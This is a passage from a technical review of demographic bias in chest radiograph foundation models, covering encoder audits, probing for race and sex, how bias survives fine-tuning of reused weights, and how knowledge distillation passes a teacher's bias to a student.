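Sourget and colleagues' plots suggest some caution about the method. Principal components show whether an attribute is among the largest sources of variation, so they can miss an attribute that a probe predicts easily. For example, a probe predicts sex from the baseline's features with an AUROC above 0.90, yet none of the baseline's main modes differed significantly between women and men. The audit established that sex and race shift the features of Google's encoder along the directions that also carry disease,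 which is a more specific finding than that the features encode those attributes.

#### Effects on disease detection

Such a shift does not necessarily affect a diagnosis, so the auditors also trained three disease classifiers on the frozen features of Google's encoder: a linear one and two small neural networks, with three and five hidden layers. They measured performance with Youden's J at a shared threshold and compared each group's result with the same model's average over all groups.

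For "no finding", J was 6.8 to 7.8% below average for women, depending on the classifier. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7 to 11.6% below average for Black patients. These percentages are relative, so 11% below an average J of 0.50 would be 0.445.

The baseline had gaps in the same direction. The J values that Glocker and colleagues published for it in their earlier study, also on resampled CheXpert images, work out to roughly 3% below average for women on "no finding" and 5% below average for Black patients on effusion. The gaps with Google's encoder were about twice as large.

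A misplaced threshold can cause a gap in J, as it did for the invented groups A and B in the first section. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap here, because the auditors found similarly enlarged gaps in AUROC. The classifiers built on Google's encoder also performed worse overall than the baseline, and for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), performance dropped sharply in every group.

#### Limits of the comparison

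The baseline had the advantage of training on CheXpert, so all of its weights adapted to Stanford's patients, machines and labelling software, and the test images came from the same hospital. Google's encoder had to stay frozen, so it kept everything it had learned in pretraining. The auditors acknowledge that freezing it may explain part of the difference in performance. Google's encoder was also trained to separate normal from abnormal images, while the baseline was trained to predict 14 separate labels.

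The comparison combines at least four differences, any of which could have widened the gaps: the pretraining images, the training method, whether the encoder had seen CheXpert, and whether its weights could change. The auditors write that the large share of images from India may have contributed to the differences between race groups, but they had too little information about the training data to trace the bias to a source. The audit does not isolate the effect of country of origin, which would require training the same encoder twice with the same method, once on Indian and once on American images, with the same number of images and mix of diseases. The auditors suggest adding known biases to simulated data, one at a time.

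It is also unclear how closely the shifted features and the weaker performance are connected. The auditors found both in the same model but did not test whether removing the shift would close the performance gap. They examined one encoder on patients from one American hospital. Whatever the cause of the gaps, the audit is a good reason for a hospital to test this encoder on each group before using it.

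### Three adapters on RAD-DINO

In the audit, a model whose features separated the groups more strongly also had larger gaps in performance. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tested whether stronger separation still accompanies larger gaps when the encoder stays the same. Glocker is also an author of this study. The team froze RAD-DINO and trained three kinds of adapter (the part that turns the encoder's features into a prediction) to recognise eight findings in MIMIC-CXR.

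The simplest adapter was a linear classifier on the 768 numbers that RAD-DINO's final layer uses to summarize the image. Another adapter put a small neural network between those numbers and the classifier. The most elaborate, called attention pooling, also used features of individual image patches from four of the encoder's twelve layers. It learned which patches to weight most for each finding and had about 38 million trainable parameters, compared with 0.6 million for the small network.

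After training the adapters for disease, Gupta and colleagues froze them as well and probed them for race and sex. They repeated this for four choices of layers in attention pooling. The table gives the AUROC for race, sex and, as an example of a clinical task, pneumonia.

| Adapter | Asian | Black | White | Sex | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.876 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.997 | 0.791 |
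| Small network | 0.771 | 0.809 | 0.831 | 0.989 | 0.812 |
| Attention pooling, layers 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.855 |
| Attention pooling, layers 2 to 5 | 0.864 | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.987 | 0.839 |
| Attention pooling, layers 9 to 12 | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.852 |
| Attention pooling, layers 2, 3, 11, 12 | 0.939 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.999 | 0.842 |

Sex was almost perfectly predictable in every case, so its predictability can't explain why some adapters had larger group differences than others. The predictability of race varied more. The small network encoded race least, perhaps because training it to detect disease discarded some of the information the encoder supplied. The network was still more accurate than the linear classifier on all eight findings, so a model can lose information about race and improve at its task.

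Attention pooling on layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 was more accurate still, and encoded race much more strongly. The stronger race signal may come partly from the probe itself, because a more capable probe usually recovers more information. The probe for the two simpler adapters was a linear classifier on a fixed list of numbers. Attention pooling has no such list, so its probe also learned how to weight the patches.

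Gupta and colleagues then compared each group's AUROC with the overall AUROC for each finding, using test images resampled to represent the groups equally. The more accurate adapters did not consistently have smaller gaps. Compared with the linear classifier, attention pooling narrowed the differences between race groups for lung lesions but widened those between frontal and side views for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

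Of the four choices of layers, the early layers encoded race least but had the largest group differences, for example between race groups in detecting consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung). Layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 encoded race strongly and also had some of the largest differences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the strength of encoding does not predict how fair a model will be.

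They compared the gaps between adapters without testing whether the ranking could be due to chance, and with eight findings and several groups, some gaps will be large by chance. They also studied only one encoder on one hospital's patients, and used only AUROC, which doesn't measure the shifts at a shared threshold that the dispute over underdiagnosis was about. These are good reasons not to generalize from the early-layer result, but one clear exception is enough to show that an auditor can't infer group differences from a probe.

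By contrast, Inside Precision Medicine describes a study in which models that predicted demographics more accurately also had larger gaps in accuracy between men and women and between Black and White patients. This correlation doesn't show that encoding demographics causes the gaps, because the models also differ in other ways. Gupta and colleagues removed many of those differences by keeping the encoder fixed, but they compared far fewer models.

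In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) probed a single network trained on CheXpert and predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. The performance gaps had the opposite order, averaging 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race over four diseases. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common a disease is, and heart enlargement is considerably more common among Black patients in CheXpert. The gap for race is also the largest of several differences between three groups. The true contrast may therefore be smaller, but the most strongly encoded attribute clearly did not have the widest gap.

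### What an auditor can conclude from a probe

If a probe predicts race well, a classifier trained on the same features could use race to predict disease. Whether it does depends on the labels, the training data and the classifier. To interpret the result, the auditor needs to run the same probe on an untrained network and on one trained only on photographs. If the probe does about equally well on all three networks, race is easy to recover from the images, and the auditor has learned little about the encoder.

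A failed probe is potentially more informative than a successful one, because a classifier can't use information that its features don't contain. But the auditor has to try more than a linear probe, as the results for MedCLIP show, and have enough patients from each group to train the probes. A failed probe for race also doesn't rule out errors caused by bedside views, chest drains or other clues that don't identify the patient's group.

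An auditor can test whether a model uses an attribute by removing it and seeing what changes. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* applied this test by deleting from the features whatever a linear classifier could use to predict sex, race or age, then training new disease classifiers on what was left. With BiomedCLIP, the rate of missed disease was originally 16.7 percentage points higher in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. After the deletion, the gap was 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap between Black and White patients also shrank with BiomedCLIP, but not by enough to exclude chance, and it barely changed with RAD-DINO.

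This is better evidence that the model uses the information than any probe, at least for age. It is not conclusive, because age and disease are correlated and deleting age also deletes some information about disease. Overall AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The deletion was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's altered features with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before.

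Mottez and colleagues examined the classifier directly by calculating how much each feature contributed to a prediction of heart enlargement. One of the five most influential features raised the score in some groups and lowered it in others, whether patients were grouped by sex, age or race. A probe of the encoder could not have revealed this difference in the classifier's response.

An auditor who suspects a spurious correlation can skip the probe and compare performance on images with and without the suspected clue. Sourget and colleagues tested their six encoders on pneumothorax cases with and without a chest drain, and five detected the condition better when a drain was present. The test needs drain labels, but it directly measures the error that the shortcut causes.

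## How bias passes through reused weights

Fine-tuning changes a teacher's weights only as much as needed to fit the new images. If the teacher relies on a clue that never occurs in a hospital's own images, fine-tuning on them may not remove that reliance. Testing on similar images would not reveal the problem, because they also lack the clue. The error would appear only when a patient's image contains it.

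### A weight that never changes

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier. Logistic regression converts the weighted sum of an image's features, the score *s*, into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Let the label *y* be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. For each training image **x**, gradient descent changes the weights **w** like this:

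**w** ← **w** + *η*(*y* − *p*)**x**

The learning rate *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and *y* − *p* is the error of the prediction. Both are single numbers, so each step adds a multiple of the training image to the weights. After any number of steps on the hospital's *n* images, the weights are

**w** = **w**_source + *c*₁**x**₁ + *c*₂**x**₂ + … + *c*ₙ**x**ₙ

where the *c*'s are numbers that depend on the errors along the way. A feature that is zero in all *n* images is zero in every term after the first, so its weight is still the source weight.

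Suppose a classifier has a constant of −2, a weight of 0.5 on a lung shadow and a weight of 1 on a marker, such as letters that another hospital prints on its bedside images. The local hospital, which doesn't use the marker, trains the classifier further. Its first image shows a shadow in a patient who has the disease. The score is −1.5, so the predicted risk is 18% and the error is 0.82. With a learning rate of 0.1, the constant and the shadow weight each rise by 0.082. The marker weight stays at 1 because the marker's input is 0.

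Suppose by the end of training a patient with a shadow but no marker gets a score of −1, or a predicted risk of 27%. The marker weight is still 1. If a later patient has the same shadow and the marker, the score is 0 and the predicted risk is 50%. With a threshold of 40%, the marker alone would turn a negative result into a positive one.

The argument also covers combinations of features. The local images can change the weights only along directions that the images themselves span, and 500 images span at most 500 directions. A classifier on the 768 features of RAD-DINO would have at least 268 directions left in which the source weights stay as they were. (Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, can move the weights in some of these directions. They still can't move a weight whose input is always zero.)

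Most developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on the local images restores useful weights, but nothing restores the marker weight, so it slowly fades. How much it fades depends on the settings. In one of Salman and colleagues' experiments, on photographs of cats and dogs, a weight that received no other updates would have lost less than 0.1% of its value. In another, on faces, weight decay was 200 times stronger and such a weight would have lost roughly 40%. In the example above, a 40% loss would lower the risk for the patient with the marker from 50% to about 40%, still well above 27%.

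Deep networks are less predictable than linear models. A filter that responds to printed letters may also respond to the edges of ribs, so training on local images without letters can still change it, making its response to letters weaker or stronger. The linear result holds only in part. If a unit responds to the marker but is inactive on every local image, its outgoing weights receive no updates. Few units in a real network are likely to be so specialised, so whether a bias survives has to be tested by experiment.

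### Biases planted in everyday photographs

Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures learned to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the network to other tasks, such as recognising birds, using images without squares, and measured how often adding the square spoiled a correct answer:

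attack success rate = Pr[ *C*(*T*(**x**)) ≠ *y* | *C*(**x**) = *y* ]

Here *C* is the classifier and *T* adds the square. The name comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker secretly plants such a trigger in the training data. A square may confuse any classifier a little, so the researchers ran the same test on networks pretrained on unmodified ImageNet.

With frozen features, the square did more damage on every new dataset tested when the network had been pretrained on the modified images. A new last layer with random starting weights had replaced the old classifier, so the bias must have come from the features. An encoder that has learned to associate the square with dogs probably gives any image containing the square more dog-like features, which changes the output of a new classifier that uses some of those features for another purpose.

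Fine-tuning the full network instead reduced the transfer of bias but didn't eliminate it. The main experiments used ResNet-18, a fairly small network. With frozen features, several other designs tested on one dataset transferred the square as reliably as ResNet-18, but after full fine-tuning they were less affected by it than ResNet-18 was.

Including more squares in the pretraining images made the original network more sensitive to them but had no such effect on the adapted network. Even a small proportion of squares was enough for the bias to transfer. A developer therefore can't assume that a clue is harmless because it was rare in the teacher's data.

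The researchers then tried to remove the bias by adding squares at random to the new training images, so that the square no longer predicted any class. Full fine-tuning on these images corrected the bias, but some of it remained when the features were frozen.

#### People, faces and fences

A coloured square is an unusually simple clue, so Salman and colleagues repeated the test with clues that occur naturally. In one experiment, the network learned to distinguish dogs from cats in photographs where people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. They then adapted it using 485 photographs of each animal, none of which showed a person. The adapted network was still highly sensitive to people, whether they froze its features or fine-tuned the whole network. This resembles the linear example, because the new images contained nothing that could correct the mistake.

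The experiment on faces is a harder test. It used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train a network to classify faces as young or old. Of the 5,000 young faces, 4,000 were women, and of the 5,000 old faces, 4,000 were men, so the network learned to use gender as a clue to age. The network was then adapted separately to three other sets of 10,000 faces. Women made up 100%, 80% or 50% of both the young and the old faces in these sets, so gender did not predict age in any of them. Each time, the adapted network was more sensitive to gender than one whose pretraining faces had been balanced, including with full fine-tuning.

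Finally, they looked for biases already in ImageNet. A yellow circle makes an ImageNet network more likely to predict "tennis ball", a wire pattern "chain-link fence", and a hat "cowboy hat". They adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles with none of these classes, and pasted each pattern onto the test images. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while the predictions of networks trained only on CIFAR-10 barely changed. The wire pattern and yellow circle had similar effects on networks adapted to other tasks, including recognising birds and types of scenery.

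These tests show that ordinary pretraining leaves traces that the new task's data could not have produced. They are weaker evidence of how often such traces cause errors, because few real photographs have a wire fence pasted across them.

### Correcting the bias with new data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They compared a network pretrained to recognise gender in CelebA with three control networks pretrained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and measured how much the false positive rate differed between women and men.

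The network pretrained on gender had a larger gap than any of the controls for 4 of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Wang and Russakovsky examined three possible reasons why the bias transfers to some attributes and not others.

Two factors significantly predicted how much bias an attribute inherited, though the analysis had only 22 data points and the estimates are imprecise. The first is the correlation between the attribute and gender in the fine-tuning data. If most people with earrings in those images are women, a network that already recognises women can use gender to predict earrings, and training reinforces this. The second is salience, meaning how easy the attribute is to learn compared with gender. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on images in which the attribute and gender always occurred together, then tested it on images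 in which they didn't, to see which one it had learned. Eyeglasses are easy to learn, but a slightly open mouth is hard, so the network is more likely to use gender to predict it.

The third factor is the number of fine-tuning images, which Wang and Russakovsky varied from 16 to about 130,000. The gender network and the control had similar gaps after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags, where the correlation was stronger and the attribute harder to learn. Networks trained from scratch had smaller gaps than either, but were much less accurate until they had nearly all the data.

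More data did not always help. In a similar experiment on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Wang and Russakovsky used images in which the objects were strong clues to gender. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 fine-tuning images widened the difference between the gender network and its control. They suspect the correlation was so strong that the network benefited from continuing to rely on it. A hospital that doubles its training set without changing the mix of patients or how staff take the images could have the same problem.

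#### Changing who is in the fine-tuning set

Since a developer can't easily change a teacher's pretraining data, Wang and Russakovsky changed the fine-tuning data. In their eye-bag task, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. They kept that share in the test images but raised it in the fine-tuning images, either by replacing some images or by giving more weight to existing images of the under-represented kind. The table shows the results for a network pretrained with MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled photographs. The gap is the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

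| Women among people with eye bags | AUROC, new images | Gap, new images | AUROC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Replacing images worked better than reweighting them, presumably because new images add information that reweighting can't. But reweighting requires no new images, and the first step reduced the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of AUROC. With only 128 fine-tuning images, the shares had to change more for a similar effect.

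Separate thresholds for women and men might have closed some of the gap without retraining. The experiment shows that a developer can make the finished model's errors more equal, which probably matters more to a hospital than whether the network still encodes information about gender. It doesn't show that the network has lost that information.

#### Objects the teacher has never seen

Wang and Russakovsky also tested under-representation. A teacher that has seen soap only in pump bottles, for example, may be worse at recognising a bar of soap. To imitate this, they combined pairs of CelebA attributes into single classes, such as "light hair" for blond and brown hair, and pretrained each network on only one of the two kinds. After fine-tuning on 128 images, using a teacher that had missed one kind lowered the final model's AUROC on that kind by 0.124, averaged over 12 pairs. After fine-tuning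 on 1,024 images, the drop was 0.036.

They then used Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from countries and homes with very different incomes. They fine-tuned networks on 128 images to recognise 15 kinds of object. In the first version, 10% of the images came from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, whose photographs come mainly from wealthier regions. A prediction counted as correct if the right object was among the network's top five answers.

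A teacher pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, while one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically varied collection, reached 13.1%. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the Dollar Street share to 20%, the ImageNet teacher reached 21.7%. Those roughly 13 relevant images raised accuracy more than switching to the better-suited GeoDE teacher did.

The result is encouraging for a hospital that can't choose where its teacher's images came from, but the comparison is uneven because the GeoDE teacher was fine-tuned without the extra Dollar Street images. It might have done better still with them. All three accuracies are also very low, and a hospital could not use a model that is wrong nearly four times out of five.

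### Why the two studies differ

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. This explains the result of the yellow square experiment well, since adding squares at random to the new data removed the bias when all the weights could change but left some of it when layers were frozen.

In Salman and colleagues' experiment with faces, gender bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for their slowest attribute. But the two experiments tested somewhat different things. Salman and colleagues gave the network the same task before and during fine-tuning, so the link between gender and age was useful from the start. Wang and Russakovsky's teacher had learned gender but had never learned to connect it with earrings or eye bags. They also used a larger network and searched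 for the best learning rate and weight decay, whereas Salman and colleagues used fixed settings. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study varied them one at a time.

The two studies also use different standards. Salman and colleagues say a bias has transferred if the adapted network is more sensitive to the clue than one with a clean teacher. Wang and Russakovsky ask whether a developer can make the gap small enough without losing much accuracy. A network could meet Wang and Russakovsky's standard and still be more sensitive to the clue than one with a clean teacher.

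Retraining can sometimes correct bias even when the earlier layers are frozen. Wang and Russakovsky cite a study by Kirichenko and colleagues, who overcame spurious correlations in CelebA by retraining only the last layer, though they had about 130,000 images for the retraining. The final classifier can learn to ignore a misleading feature if the encoder also provides a useful one and the training data show which one is misleading, but it cannot separate two clues that the encoder has merged into the same features.

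A hospital with only 500 radiographs faces both problems. It will often freeze the encoder because it has too few images to train one, and those images may not contain the clue. If one patient in 500 has a certain device, more than a third of random samples of 500 patients will include nobody with it. Neither full fine-tuning nor reweighting would help with such a sample, because no local image contradicts what the teacher learned about the device.

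When the hospital can name a clue, a targeted search for images is more useful than a larger random sample. If the developer suspects that the teacher uses chest drains to detect pneumothorax, the most valuable images are of patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, and of patients with a drain whose lung has re-expanded. The developer should add both kinds to the training data and keep some aside for testing. The photographs of soap and eye bags suggest that a few dozen images could make a difference, but that number may not hold for radiographs, where the signs of disease are often subtler.

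### Tests on medical images

In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared teachers pretrained on ImageNet with teachers pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MR and ultrasound images. They planted a misleading clue in the local data instead of the pretraining data. The clue was a small tag, slight smoothing, faint noise, or the patient's sex. They fine-tuned the networks on between 248 and 500 radiographs or CT slices, varying how often the clue accompanied the disease, then tested them on images in which the clue appeared only in patients without the disease.

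The two teachers did about equally well on ordinary test images, but the ImageNet teacher usually did worse on the reversed ones. For lung masses on CT, the tag lowered its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.02, so the network ranked almost every healthy slice above the diseased ones. With the RadImageNet teacher, the AUROC fell to 0.22. The gap was wider with smoothing, where the AUROC was 0.01 for the ImageNet teacher and 0.60 for the RadImageNet teacher. It was smaller, at 0.12 on average, when the clue was the patient's sex on chest radiographs. The teachers hardly differed when the clue was noise in radiographs, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no radiographs.

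A teacher can therefore pass on a tendency to learn certain shortcuts as well as the shortcuts themselves. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that letters help networks recognise some ImageNet objects, such as computer keyboards, so a network pretrained on ImageNet readily detects a lettered tag. But on CT, networks trained from random weights did about as badly as those pretrained on ImageNet, so RadImageNet may have protected the networks rather than ImageNet having harmed them.

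The most direct medical evidence that fine-tuning leaves a pretrained model's bias in place comes from Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each patch of the image contributes to the next step of processing. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found one head in a transformer pretrained on ImageNet that often concentrated on the top left corner of a chest radiograph, where hospitals print text. In 123 of 200 images from a COVID-19 collection, the head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre, and usually far more. When they replaced the text with artificial tissue, the head's attention to the lungs increased by about half in those 123 images and didn't change in the others.

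After the last two layers were trained on radiographs, the head still attended to the corner in 122 of the 123 images. After all the layers were trained, it did so in 121. The average ratio of corner to lung attention fell only from 36 to 29.

This fits Salman and colleagues' results, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned on 200 images with a very low learning rate, so the weights can't have moved far. They also measured the head's attention, not the model's predictions. When they switched the head off in a separate classifier trained on CheXpert, 5% of the predictions changed, and predictions for images with corner attention were no more likely to change than the rest. Switching off two more heads gave similar results. They conclude that many other components also carry the text signal, but the classifier may not use it. One could test which explanation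 is right by changing the text on the images and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi think the bias persists because the text predicts the disease in the local data, so training never discourages the network from using it. They did not test this explanation, which is Wang and Russakovsky's argument about correlation. They propose testing it by fine-tuning one network on images with the text and another on the same number of images without it.

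Evidence from medical imaging also supports correcting a biased network after training. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a small balanced dataset to reduce bias in models for skin images and chest radiographs, mainly by changing the weights that contributed more to the bias than to the diagnosis. The need for such a selective method suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data may not always be enough.

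#### When differences between teachers disappear

Some later studies find little connection between a teacher's bias and the finished model's. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) attached each of ten CLIP models, which learn to match photographs with captions, to the same language model. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them, using more than half a million captioned images and further examples. They measured bias by gender, skin tone and similar attributes before and after, in 28 combinations, and found no statistically significant correlations.

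The researchers' explanation is that all ten teachers had to adapt to the same language model, which made their features more alike. The average similarity between the models rose from 0.940 to 0.994. This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's finding that enough new data makes the choice of teacher less important, and it shows that a frozen encoder need not determine the outcome if plenty of training follows. However, with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest was 0.61, so a moderate effect is still possible. The study also used half a million training images, which few hospitals have.

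Starting from a pretrained network may also be no worse for fairness than training from scratch. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that ImageNet weights improved overall performance on seven datasets without harming fairness. Wang and Russakovsky's networks, by contrast, had smaller gaps between women and men when trained from scratch on little data. But a network that has barely learned to recognise eye bags can be equally bad at it for both groups, so a small gap is weak evidence for training from scratch.

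For radiographs, much of the evidence on group differences comes from frozen encoders. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern of error rates even when the encoder's weights were random, so a gap between groups does not by itself show that the teacher passed on a bias. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* also covers only small classifiers on frozen features, and leaves open whether its results hold after full fine-tuning. To measure bias transfer as Salman and colleagues did, researchers would have to pretrain two encoders on sets of radiographs that differ only in a planted clue, then fine-tune both on the same few hundred images from another hospital.

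## How bias passes through a teacher's predictions

A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities can acquire the teacher's bias without copying any of its weights. If the teacher underestimates the risk of disease in one group of patients, the student learns to underestimate it too. Training the student on true labels at the same time reduces this error, by an amount that depends on how heavily the developer weights the labels in the loss.

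The studies in this section examine how distillation itself affects bias, and none of them tested medical images. They used faces, everyday photographs, handwritten digits, artificial shapes and text. Some medical training methods do use a teacher, but they use it deliberately to reduce bias.

### The distillation loss

For each class *i*, a classifier computes a raw score *z*ᵢ and then turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a number *T*, called the temperature:

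*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (e^(*z*₁/*T*) + e^(*z*₂/*T*) + …)

Suppose a teacher's scores for three diseases are 6, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. At temperature 4, they are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the student gets a much clearer signal about how the teacher rates the two less likely diseases. At very high temperatures, all the probabilities are nearly equal and the signal disappears.

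The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

*L* = *λT*² *H*(**t**(*T*), **s**(*T*)) + (1 − *λ*) *H*(**y**, **s**(1))

Here **t**(*T*) and **s**(*T*) are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature *T*, and **y** is the true label, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. *H* is the cross-entropy, *H*(**a**, **b**) = −Σ *a*ᵢ log *b*ᵢ, which for a given **a** is smallest when **b** equals **a**. The weight *λ* lies between 0 (labels only) and 1 (teacher only). Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's gradient by a factor of roughly *T*², and multiplying the term by *T*² compensates. Some studies omit this factor, and some use *λ* for the weight on the labels instead.

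#### A worked example

Suppose 80% of the patients in each of two groups, C and D, have a disease. The teacher assigns everyone in group C a risk of 0.8, which is correct, and everyone in group D a risk of 0.6. If the student assigns group D a risk of *q*, its average loss for that group at temperature 1 is

−[0.6*λ* + 0.8(1 − *λ*)] log *q* − [0.4*λ* + 0.2(1 − *λ*)] log(1 − *q*)

This is smallest when *q* equals the first bracket, which simplifies to 0.8 − 0.2*λ*. A student flexible enough to learn a separate risk for each group therefore learns 0.7 for group D if *λ* is 0.5, and 0.61 if *λ* is 0.95. It learns 0.8 for group C in both cases. With a shared threshold of 0.65, the student trained with *λ* = 0.5 would call everyone in both groups positive, while the student trained with *λ* = 0.95 would call everyone in group D negative, including the 80% who are ill.

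The number of patients doesn't appear in the result, so more data would not reduce the bias. But when there is very little data, the teacher may still reduce the student's error despite its bias. If the hospital has labels for only five patients in group D, a student that learns from the labels alone will typically miss the true risk by 0.18. With *λ* at 0.5, the typical error is 0.13. With 500 patients, the errors are 0.02 without the teacher and 0.10 with it.

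*PCoreSet* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted average of label and teacher prediction to prove a more general result. If a teacher's predictions fall into a few clusters, so will those of a student that closely matches the average. In the paper's experiments, distillation raised a student's accuracy from 33% to 61% with about eight labelled ImageNet photographs per class and 100,000 unlabelled ones, for which the teacher's prediction was the only target. The hospitals with the most to gain from a teacher are therefore those with the fewest labels for correcting it.

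A higher temperature doesn't remove the teacher's error in the worked example. If *λ* is 1, the student learns a risk of 0.6 for group D at any temperature, because training softens both sets of probabilities in the same way. If *λ* is 0.5 and the temperature is 4, the student learns about 0.70, nearly the same as before. Without the factor *T*², it would learn 0.79, but only because the teacher would then have little influence on training.

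### A fair student with an unfair teacher

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a student that is fair on its own becomes unfair by imitating a teacher. They trained networks to classify gender in FairFace, a collection of face photographs from seven race groups. The teacher and student had the same architecture but different training images. The teacher's set contained 4,000 faces from each of six groups and none from the group labelled Race 3. The student's set contained 3,850 faces in total, 2,000 of them from Race 3. They chose this mix so that a network trained on it would be about equally accurate for all groups.

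Without a teacher, the student was roughly fair, as intended. The teacher was more accurate on average but did relatively poorly on Race 3. When the student also learned to match the teacher's probabilities, its accuracy improved overall, but less for Race 3 than for the other groups, even though the student had true labels for 2,000 faces from Race 3.

The distilled student could still be the better choice for every group, since a group that improves less still improves. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one network design, with a teacher trained without data from the disadvantaged group. It shows that distillation can make a fair student unfair, but not how often this happens.

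#### Behaviour on images the student never sees

The student can also pick up behaviour from its teacher that its own training images don't show. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours, so that its predictions changed little when the colours did. They then trained students on unaltered photographs. A student trained without a teacher gave the same answer for the original and recoloured versions of an image 71% of the time. This rose to 74% with an ordinary teacher and 82% with the colour-trained teacher.

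Digit recognition showed a similar effect. The teacher learned from grey and coloured digits, while the students learned only from grey ones. Distillation raised student accuracy on coloured digits from 73% to 92%. This transfer was useful, but a harmful response to images outside the student's training data could presumably transfer in the same way.

Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier. Many different sets of weights can separate the same labelled images, so labels alone don't determine which weights the student learns. A teacher's score also indicates how far an image lies from the teacher's decision boundary. A linear student with *m* features has *m* weights and a constant to learn, so *m* + 1 suitable images with exact teacher scores are enough to recover the teacher's classifier.

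The images are suitable only if they vary in every direction, and they don't in the previous section's example, where the marker never appears on the local hospital's images. A linear student trained from scratch on those images would learn nothing about the teacher's marker weight, whereas a model started from the teacher's weights would keep it. Distillation may therefore protect against some clues that reused weights would pass on, but the experiment with digits is a reason not to rely on this in deep networks.

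The student's architecture also matters. In a separate test with colour changes, a ResNet student without a teacher gave consistent answers 61% of the time. A ResNet teacher raised this to 75%, but a transformer teacher only to 62%. A hospital that distils a transformer such as RAD-DINO into a small convolutional network might transfer fewer of the transformer's quirks, but it would still train the student to match any errors in the teacher's predictions.

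### Temperature, classes and groups

Overall accuracy can hide large changes in individual classes. For each setting, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained five teachers, five students distilled with a weight of 0.8 on the teacher, and five students without a teacher. They divided each class's accuracy by the model's overall accuracy and tested whether the ratio differed between the three kinds of model.

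They also measured fairness on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, using a network that detects smiles. One of their two measures of group fairness is the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the group differences in sensitivity and false positive rate. The table compares results from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with the difference between younger and older faces in CelebA.

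| Temperature | ImageNet classes that differ from a student without a teacher | ImageNet classes that differ from the teacher | Equalised odds difference by age, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 | 5.67 |
| 5 | 190 | 218 | 5.39 |
| 10 | 408 | 86 | 4.98 |
| 20 | 427 | 77 | 5.12 |
| 30 | 315 | 152 | 5.52 |
| 40 | 223 | 238 | 6.05 |

At temperature 10, results for 408 classes differed significantly from those of a student trained without a teacher, although overall accuracy rose only about two points, from 68.6% to 70.8%. Some classes became relatively easier for the student and others harder. About 50 of 1,000 classes would show a difference by chance at the significance level used, so the 77 that changed at temperature 2 are weak evidence, but 408 is far more than chance would explain.

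As the temperature rose to 10, the student's pattern of strong and weak classes came to resemble the teacher's. Over the same range, the students in the face experiment became fairer. At temperatures of 30 and 40, both trends reversed. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute the reversal to the teacher's probabilities becoming almost uniform. Their published formula omits the factor *T*². If their training omitted it too, that would also have weakened the teacher's influence at high temperatures.

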